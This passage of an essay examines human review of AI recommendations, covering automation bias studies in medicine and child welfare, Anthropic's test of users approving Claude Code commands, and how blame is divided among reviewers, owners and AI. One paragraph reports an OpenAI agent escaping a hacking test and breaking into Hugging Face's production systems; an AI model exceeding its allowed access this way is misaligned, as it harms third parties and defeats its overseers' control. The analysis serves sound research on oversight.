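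The second measure rates how reasonable the reviewer's action was. If U(*x*) is the expected value of an action, given what the reviewer knew, and *x*\* is the best action available, the rating is

e^U(*x*) / e^U(*x*\*).

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. A caseworker who has seen only the high score thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the cleaner qualifies, so refusal is the better option and gets the top rating of 1. A caseworker who has read the payslips should put the chance at, say, 90 per cent. Refusing is then worth −0.8 and paying 0.8, a difference of 1.6, so refusal is rated e^−1.6, or about 0.2.

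It seems right that someone who read the payslips and still refused should get a lower rating. But the rating takes the reviewer's information as given, so a caseworker can get the top rating by not opening the file. The rating also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If a right decision counted for 3 and a wrong one for −3, the refusal that scored 0.2 would score less than 0.01.

None of these measures assesses duty or blame. Douer and Meyer recognise this when they distinguish the duties of a person's role from the person's causal contribution. A caseworker with a share of 0.08 may have had no time to read the files, or may have had time and not read them. The other 0.92 doesn't show that the software is to blame either, because people chose its training data and threshold.

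### Automation bias and fading attention

Reviewers improve decisions only if they override mistaken recommendations, and several habits make this harder. One is automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that it can make people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error) or act on a wrong recommendation, for example by approving a mistaken refusal (a commission error). Complex tasks and time pressure may make automation bias worse, while being accountable to others reduces it.

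People can also trust a system too little. People who have seen a system make mistakes may ignore it even when they know it is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The students with poor judgement in Douer and Meyer's factory also gave the good system too little weight, but they did so because they overestimated their own judgement.

Reviewers can also lose vigilance after a long run of cases in which checking turns up no errors, even if they have no special faith in the machine. Making the system more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

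*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

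### A child-welfare hotline with faulty scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging results in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a machine-learning system that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the screen marked the call for "mandatory" investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

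The county later discovered that a technical fault had fed the system some wrong inputs, such as zeros where database queries should have returned records. Some scores were too low and others too high, though most were close to correct. This gave the researchers a rare chance to see how trained staff respond to wrong scores in real cases. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions staff had made up to the end of 2017.

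Staff often resisted scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The outcomes supported their choices, as more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that range.

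Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 66 per cent of all calls marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those that the system had marked only because of the fault.

The results don't show that staff noticed the errors. A worker who listened to the call, read the family's records and gave the score some weight would make decisions closer to the correct score without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the screen had shown the inputs behind each score. They add that staff might instead have trusted that summary and stopped looking at the records.

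The study also treats the recalculated score as the right answer, although that score was only a prediction. The study therefore shows that staff could make up for bad inputs, which is easier than making up for a pattern that the model has learned wrongly. Staff could find the missing information in the county's records. In the benefits office, the old decisions also contain the mistake about four-weekly pay, and the caseworkers make the same mistake.

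### Doctors and language models

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Most recent experiments on catching errors involve doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported a trial of GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the main figures. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors without it. Doctors in both groups took about nine minutes per case.

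Later trials found clearer benefits. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two of them. In a 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI helped doctors whether it gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Doctors with AI did not reliably beat AI alone in either trial. This fits Douer and Meyer's finding, since a doctor who is less accurate than the system can easily replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones.

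Other researchers have planted errors to see whether doctors catch them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors whose advice was sound scored 84.9 per cent on average, while those whose advice contained serious errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, it was about 28 points for each.

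However, the trial had no group without AI, so some of the gap may exist because the second group had good advice on half as many cases, not because bad advice misled them.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin conditions, first alone and then with advice from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites them in its answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. After seeing the advice, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

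Whether doctors kept their own answers seems to have depended a lot on how they judged CORA's citations. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors who thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, compared with 8 of 23 for those who thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, and a doctor who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Even so, the sources a system picks are a weak check on its answer.

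The format of a system's advice also affects how often reviewers repeat its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's suggestions in different formats. Some saw a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. When the first was wrong, these radiologists gave it as their own diagnosis in 63 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on whether the explanation beside it was sound. With a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning, the figure was 25 to 31 per cent.

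Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate overall, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI. Radiologists followed the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it, so the improvement may have come from something other than catching errors, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps doctors identify them.

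A doctor who agrees with a language model's wrong advice may have made the same mistake independently rather than deferred to it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) is unusual in measuring how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but showed its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time if they could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if they couldn't.

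The difference was not statistically significant, and one of the study's authors works for the company that makes the assistant. But if the figures are roughly right, more than two thirds of the agreement would have happened anyway, so counting all of it as automation bias would greatly exaggerate the problem.

Harm also depends on how often the system is wrong. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined tissue with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and accuracy fell after AI advice in only 32. In 12 of those, the pathologist had adopted the model's wrong answer. Trials that plant errors in half the cases can show whether doctors can be misled, but they are a poor guide to how many patients a tool with a 2 per cent error rate would harm.

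### Approving an AI agent's actions

Many AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer ask the user's permission before each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks before running a command, for example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's proposals when it presents a whole plan.

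The 97 per cent figure proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them. It does show another weakness in Douer and Meyer's formula. Claude always recommends going ahead, so knowing its recommendation removes no uncertainty about what the user will do. The formula would therefore give a user who approves almost everything the maximum share of responsibility, 1.

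Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task without knowing what the company was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. An automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

Testers blocked only six commands that the checker would have allowed. Adding human review to the checker would therefore have blocked 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point.

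The test also gives direct evidence that testers' attention fades. They refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after answering 50 or more requests. The checker did equally well throughout.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with the checker as the default, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer whose own files are at risk might review the commands more carefully. Even so, 13.6 per cent is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

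Mistakes in ordinary use are often less obvious. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different ways that agents fail. The failures they rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These are opinions rather than test results, but they suggest that a reviewer could catch most of an agent's errors and still miss the most severe ones.

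### What workload does

A reviewer who has to check 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day without breaks has an average of 96 seconds for each. That is about a sixth of the time doctors spent on each case in the GPT-4 trial by Goh and colleagues.

A caseworker who needs fifteen minutes to find and read a claimant's payslips can't do so for 300 claims in a day. By spending ten seconds on most claims, the caseworker could find time to read 28 files in full. If 4 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, as in the invented benefits office, 12 of the 300 are errors, and 28 files picked at random would include about one of them. The caseworker would probably approve the other 11 wrong recommendations.

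A more skilled caseworker would hardly do better, because they still couldn't spot four-weekly pay in the files they hadn't opened. Reading every file would take 75 hours, so the office would need ten caseworkers instead of one.

### When review works

More time alone is not enough for reviewers to overcome flawed advice. The doctors in Pakistan had more than twelve minutes per case, and those who received flawed advice still did worse. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that reviewers need to understand when to intervene and have enough control to do it. Both depend on the reviewers' abilities, the technology and the organisation around them.

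Reviewers need information that doesn't come from the system. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had the call and the original records, while the doctors who used CORA had sources that CORA had chosen. Independent information can also come from other models. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, half of ChatGPT's advice was wrong. Some of the doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Such a signal would help less if all the models tended to make the same mistakes.

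The reviewer must also have relevant skill, but doesn't have to be better than the system overall. A caseworker who is less accurate than the model on most claims can still improve the office's decisions by using their knowledge of four-weekly pay and leaving the other claims alone. To do this, the caseworker has to know where their own judgement is better than the model's, which Douer and Meyer's students found difficult.

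Skill may also be hard to maintain. The staff in Allegheny County had learned to assess calls before the system arrived, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would resist its errors equally well. An office could have new caseworkers decide claims without the model for their first few months, and then for about a day each month.

A reviewer who finds an error must be able to act on it. Allegheny County staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop a "mandatory" investigation, but they still dropped about a third of them, so such a requirement doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding a system. People might be more reluctant if overriding it meant missing targets or irritating a manager. But the power to refuse achieves little without the other conditions. Anthropic's testers could reject any Claude Code command immediately, as its users can, yet they approved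 most of the dangerous ones.

The owner controls most of these conditions, which is relevant to who should be responsible for the errors that reviewers miss. Owners can also test whether their reviewers catch errors, much as Anthropic did. The benefits office could add twenty invented claimants with four-weekly pay to the caseworkers' lists, each with a wrong recommendation to refuse, and make sure no letters go out. If caseworkers approve all twenty refusals, the office will know that its review doesn't protect people like the cleaner.

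## Who gets blamed when a reviewed decision goes wrong

An office that tests its caseworkers with fictitious claims knows roughly how many errors they can catch, but the people who assign blame after a real mistake seldom do. A tribunal, a journalist or the claimant sees a refusal with a caseworker's name on it. How much they blame the caseworker may have little to do with how much the caseworker affected the outcome.

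### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses the term for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over what it did. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the system's reputation, and this can happen by accident or by design.

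One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so the operators relied on misleading readings. They concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

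The idea is easy to overuse, because almost anyone who makes a mistake at work can point to a badly designed system. It applies only if the person really had little control.

### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator, who was looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the crash.

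The operator in Uber's fatal self-driving crash had more control than a pure "moral crumple zone", a person who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, and Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports the board's view that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to react. The board named her distraction as the probable cause, and said Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency.

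The consequences were divided less evenly than the blame in the findings. As Htin notes in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Uber reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Prosecutors had decided not to charge the company. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame, but Uber had given her a job in which attention predictably fades and had removed the car's own last safeguard.

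### Post Office Horizon

The British Post Office scandal is a much clearer case of a crumple zone, though it involved no machine learning. Horizon is accounting software that the Post Office began installing in branches in 1999. Its developer later became part of Fujitsu. When a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of offences such as theft and false accounting, mostly in prosecutions brought by the Post Office. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts, and that Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts remotely.

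Sub-postmasters entered transactions rather than reviewing recommendations, but at the end of each accounting period they had to declare that the branch's figures were correct before they could carry on trading, which is a kind of approval. They had no way to check how Horizon had reached its totals. Many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the same problem. The Post Office received complaints from across the country, so it was far better placed than any branch to notice a pattern.

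Horizon is strong evidence that the practice of blaming users did not begin with learned systems. Its code was conventional, and engineers could trace and fix its bugs. The blame fell on sub-postmasters because the owner insisted that the software was reliable, their contract made them answer for losses, and courts presumed that the computer was working properly. Group correction was possible here too, but it came very late. In 2024, 25 years after the first installations, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single Act.

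### Do observers overrate the user's contribution?

Researchers can compare blame and contribution directly when they know how much a user could have done. Douer, Redlich and Meyer made this comparison at an Israeli cheese factory in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (2019). When an alert indicates that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor triggers this alert for a container that still holds milk. Obeying a false alert costs 5,040 shekels on average. Checking a container that turns out to be empty takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels.

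False alerts are so rare that checking isn't worthwhile. Even when the operator suspects a mistake, the chance that the container is empty is 99.8 per cent. Obeying therefore costs about 11 shekels on average, and checking about 748. A rational operator always obeys, and the formula for the reviewer's share gives that operator a score of zero.

Five employees then read a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The finance chief, the quality manager and the shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible. The control-room operator who took part thought the operator in the story bore little responsibility. The managers said that the operator should have consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled the container half an hour earlier. Consulting the supervisor would be a bad general rule, because at the factory's own prices, delaying production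 by one minute costs 50 shekels, while obeying a typical alert carries an expected loss of little more than one shekel.

Douer and colleagues acknowledge that results from five people are only anecdotal. Douer and Meyer (2020) reported a larger test in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. They put 60 students in pairs, and one student in each pair did the quality-inspection task with the rectangles while the other watched. Both then rated the inspector's responsibility from 1 to 7.

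| | Inspector's own rating | Observer's rating |
|---|---|---|
| With the accurate system | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| With the less accurate system | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Observers gave higher ratings than inspectors only when the system was accurate, and the two roles did not differ significantly overall. Observers seem to have underestimated how much a good system reduces the user's contribution. But the inspectors' measured share with the accurate system was 49 per cent, because they relied on it less than they should have, so they may have been the ones who misjudged the user's contribution. In Douer and Meyer's earlier laboratory experiment, students rated another person's responsibility much like their own.

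More recent evidence suggests that observers do hold a reviewer less responsible when the reviewer has little control. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (Liu and Li, 2026), 300 adults in China read about a legal decision that went wrong because someone had given too little weight to mitigating information. In the first version, AI only searched and organised documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that the human reviewer could inspect and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. Participants' average rating of the reviewer's responsibility, out of 7, was 5.56 in the first version, 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third.

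This counts against a strong version of Elish's argument, in which the nearest human takes the blame regardless of how much control they had. But even in the last version, the reviewer's score was close to the middle of the scale. Liu and Li's participants had also been told exactly what the reviewer could do, whereas the public knew little about the Three Mile Island control room in the first weeks after the accident, and the courts that convicted sub-postmasters did not hear about Horizon's bugs. People may well be willing to base blame on how much control someone had, and still get it wrong because the system's owner holds the information they need.

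### When the person and the machine are both wrong

When a caseworker approves a mistaken refusal, the system has made an error and the caseworker has failed to correct it. In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied the same situation using stories about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a back-up driver, either of which could be a person or a machine.

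When the main driver made no error and the back-up driver swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed a human and a machine about equally. When the main driver made the error and the back-up driver failed to intervene, they blamed the machine less than the person. In the first study, a machine that was the main driver received an average blame rating of 68 when its back-up was another machine but only 57 when its back-up was a person, although it had done the same thing in both cases. These ratings combine the car with the company behind it, so having a human who could have intervened reduced the blame on the manufacturer.

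In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, people held the supervisor more responsible, and everyone else associated with the AI less responsible, when the AI was supervised than when it was fully autonomous. A system owner who adds a reviewer may therefore receive less blame, whether or not the reviewer catches any errors.

Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame humans and machines differently. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people and found that participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers for the same mistakes. The drivers in those stories weren't sharing control, which may explain part of the difference. Awad and colleagues also found no shielding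 effect in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) comes closest to comparing a learned system with an older kind of machine. Participants judged drivers whose cars had a warning system, and assigned some of the responsibility to the system if it used AI but not if it was mechanical. If the same is true in offices, replacing rules with a learned model might make people blame the reviewer a little less. However, a mechanical warning isn't the same as rule-based software, and the AI cannot act on its share of the responsibility.

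### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people reassign fault they have given to an AI. Each of the 199 American mock jurors read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI. In one of the four, a system deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI itself. Of the participants who passed a comprehension check, 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

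Three participants began with the same answer to one of the stories and revised it in different ways:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| One increased every share in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| One moved the fault elsewhere | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The last participant ended up blaming the deployer less than before, although the deployer's AI had been partly at fault.

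Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) moved some of its share to the victim or the user. This figure is based on the assumption that the deployer should take over the whole share. If increasing everyone's share in proportion counts as neutral, the figure falls to 27 per cent. Either way, many people do not automatically treat the AI's fault as its owner's.

The "user" in this study is the person who prompts the system, which limits how far the result applies to a caseworker. Unlike someone who asks a chatbot for a diet plan, a caseworker hasn't chosen to use the system or decided what to ask it, and works for the organisation that deployed it. Jurors might therefore assign the AI's share of the blame to the employer. But a caseworker also formally approves the decision, and jurors might hold that against them. The study can't show which effect is stronger. Its finding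 about victims applies more readily to casework, since it is easy to imagine someone telling the cleaner that they should have explained their paydays.

### Radiologists before mock jurors

Research on radiologists is closer to professional review. In 2025 Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 American adults judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that, in the brain-bleed case, just over 56 per cent of mock jurors sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and 50 per cent did when an AI had also missed the bleed. When the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had dismissed the warning, 72.9 per cent sided with the patient.

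Blaming the radiologist more in that last case is defensible, because the warning was a reason to look again. The more often the AI raises false alarms, the weaker that reason is. If nine out of ten flags are false, a competent radiologist has to dismiss most of them, but a jury hears only about the one that was right. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that mock jurors were less severe when they learned the AI's error rates.

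The researchers followed this up in March 2026 with nearly 300 mock jurors. An AI again flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and in the other they read it both before and after. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) reports that jurors were almost 50 per cent more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once.

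The radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed twice, so jurors seem to have judged visible effort more than the result. That may be fair, because blame should depend partly on how careful someone was. But the hospital usually decides whether there is time for a second reading, and if it skips that reading to save time, it can expose its radiologists to more blame. Nobody knows whether reading twice would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality (AJMC, 2026).

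### The reviewer's double bind

Reviewers can be blamed both for overriding a system that was right and for following one that was wrong. Htin describes social workers who are accused of ignoring the data if they override a risk score and a tragedy follows, and of enforcing the score's bias if they follow it and it proves discriminatory.

In another of the cheese factory stories, the operator suspected a false alert, climbed up to check the container and found that the alert was correct. Most of the employees thought the operator had acted properly, but the supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker still held the operator responsible for the 750 shekels the delay had cost.

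The risk of being blamed for following AI advice rarely equals the risk of being blamed for rejecting it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient then came to harm. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, describe the American experiments as showing that lay jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice. Legal scholars had expected the opposite, warning that doctors would increase their liability by following unusual advice from an AI. Many countries leave this judgement to court-appointed experts, who may see it differently.

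In the benefits office, the imbalance comes from which mistakes people discover. Suppose a caseworker doubts 100 recommendations to refuse a claim, and would be right to override 80 of them. Overriding all 100 produces 20 wrongful payments, and if later checks find all of these, the caseworker has 20 mistakes to explain. Accepting all 100 recommendations produces 80 wrongful refusals, but if only one in ten of those claimants appeals, the caseworker has to explain just eight. Accepting the recommendations is therefore safer for the caseworker, even though it causes four times as many errors.

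The threat of blame can also lead reviewers to check a recommendation instead of simply approving it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that making people accountable for their accuracy can reduce automation bias, presumably because people look more carefully at decisions they expect to justify. Doing so requires time and information. A caseworker who has no time to read the payslips can't check everything, so accepting the system's recommendation may be the only protection from blame. In the cheese factory, by contrast, the managers were harder on the operator for following the recommendation than for checking it, probably because the ruined milk cost so much more.

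### Delegating in order to shed blame

People can also delegate a decision to avoid being punished for it. In 2012 the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published experiments in which one player chose how to divide money among four people. A fair division gave everyone the same amount, while an unfair one gave most of the money to the chooser and one other player. The chooser could also leave the decision to that other player. Those who lost out could then pay to punish either of them. When the second player made the unfair choice, most of the punishment fell on that player rather than on the one who had delegated. Choosers also delegated much more often when punishment was possible.

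In the benefits office, the organisation resembles the first player, and the caseworker resembles the second, who is handed the decision. The experiment suggests that an owner could shift blame simply by giving somebody else the final say. It probably overstates how much blame the owner would shift, though, because the second player had a free choice and a share of the profit, and a caseworker has neither.

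Delegating to software differs from delegating to a person because software can't be punished. Stout, Dennis and Wells (2014), in *The Buck Stops There*, asked 94 graduate business students whether they would let a program called TARA book their travel to job interviews. In one version TARA made the booking by itself, and in the other it needed the student's approval first. Students who felt more accountable for the arrangements were more willing to delegate the task, though the researchers had expected them to keep it for themselves.

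Stout and colleagues think that the students may have seen TARA as something to blame if a trip went wrong, but they didn't measure whether the students saw it that way. There are other explanations. For example, a student who expects to have to justify an expensive flight might trust a program to find a better one. The students also preferred the version that asked for approval, which would be odd if they wanted to avoid responsibility, because approving a booking makes it harder to disown.

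Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) studied a money-sharing game in which two parties decided together. They found no difference in how responsible or guilty people felt when their partner was a machine rather than a person. But players who decide jointly still have a real choice, and losing that choice may matter more than who the partner is.

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. After each video, the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants could also reject all the actions. The last of the ten situations always ended in a crash. Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they did not hold the developer any more responsible. Some of the responsibility they no longer felt did not shift to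 anyone who could answer for the crash.

Participants with two actions to choose from felt about as responsible as those with six. An approve button and an override button may therefore be enough to make a caseworker feel responsible, even without time to use the override properly. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer such "pseudo-choices". The option to reject every action was nearly a pseudo-choice, since it could not save the drone, and participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of their decisions.

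## Arguments for placing responsibility on the user, the owner or both

Surveys of mock jurors can't settle whether reviewers deserve the blame they receive, because that is a moral question. Some writers think the reviewer should answer for an approved mistake, some think the owner should, and some think whoever had control should. Others think that sometimes nobody deserves blame.

### The case for the reviewer

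The caseworker approved the refusal of the cleaner's claim but could have overridden it, and it would not have gone out without that approval. The caseworker had also taken a job that consists of checking claims. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) uses the term role responsibility for the tasks and duties that come with a position. If a caseworker has no duty to answer for an approval, it is hard to see what purpose the approval serves.

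A further reason to hold doctors and lawyers responsible for what they sign is that they owe duties directly to their patients or clients. An employer can't cancel those duties by adopting a machine-learning system.

Deterrence also supports this view. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that people with delegated authority know before they act that a bad decision may damage their future. A model faces no such risk, so when a person reviews its recommendation, the reviewer is the only party present who can be more careful because of the possible consequences.

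The main objection to holding users responsible is that being able to approve or override a recommendation isn't enough to make their choice free. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) gives a common philosophical condition that people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among suitable alternatives. A caseworker who has twelve minutes for a claim, but needs fifteen to find and read the payslips, has to decide without knowing the facts. Punishing that caseworker for a wrong approval is close to punishing bad luck, and it won't make the next approval better informed.

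Someone who holds the reviewer responsible could reply that the caseworker can refuse to sign. This is convincing in extreme cases, since an engineer who certifies a bridge without seeing it can't blame a busy schedule. But a caseworker who refuses to sign forty claims a day will probably lose the job to somebody who signs them, and the cleaner will be no better off. It seems fairer to expect the caseworker to tell the office that the approvals don't mean anyone has read the files.

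### The case for the owner

The office chose the software, the 0.7 threshold and the number of claims each caseworker must decide. It also receives the complaints and appeals from all 10,000 claims, so it is much better placed than a caseworker to notice that people paid every four weeks keep being refused.

The owner also gains from the arrangement. Reading the payslips for every claim would take 2,500 hours a year and cost €75,000 at €30 an hour. An office that doesn't pay for this time saves that money, while the people it wrongly refuses bear much of the harm.

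DeBardeleben notes that organisations decide whether to deploy a system, how much authority to give it, what records to keep and which risks to accept. In July 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, and nobody directed the individual steps. But OpenAI had told it to pursue advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse them and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore thinks that saying the model "went rogue" puts accountability in the wrong place.

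An organisation can pay a penalty without anyone in it changing their behaviour. If a court fines the benefits office, taxpayers pay, and the department head who ignored two complaints may keep their job. DeBardeleben adds that liability will have an effect only after the harm unless the threat of it leads to preventive controls and good records beforehand.

Errors can also happen when the owner has been careful. Ryan and colleagues say it may be unfair to hold the makers of a safety-critical system responsible for an accident if they exercised due diligence, for example by documenting why the system was acceptably safe for a defined use. An office that had tested its model, audited random claims and given caseworkers enough time could make a similar argument. It would still owe the claimant an explanation, and perhaps money, but it might not deserve blame. The arguments for holding owners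 responsible are therefore stronger for explanation and compensation than for blame.

### Accountability should follow control

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming Artificial Intelligence*, propose that people should be accountable only for what they control. They define control as understanding what is happening, being able to predict what will happen next and being able to influence it. A caseworker with an override button can influence the cleaner's claim, but can't understand or predict what will happen to it without knowing how the model treats pay dates.

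Grote and colleagues argue that control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do it. Someone who is accountable but has no control therefore can't prevent harm, while someone who has control but isn't accountable has less reason to. Both problems occur when those in control pass accountability to someone who has no control, as an office does when it gives an overloaded caseworker the "final say".

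How much control people have depends partly on how far a system adapts by itself. Grote and colleagues distinguish three levels:

| System | Who should answer for its outcomes | Who should answer for how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules, or a trained model with few parameters | The user | The developer |
| A model with many parameters, frozen during use | The developer | The developer |
| A deep neural network that keeps learning during use | The developer | The developer, or the developer's senior management if developers can't have enough control |

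Each entry for a user or developer applies only if that party has the means of control. For a simple system, users need an explanation of its recommendations, time to add their own knowledge and an assurance that nobody will punish them for overriding the system. Developers have to build the technical parts, such as the explanations.

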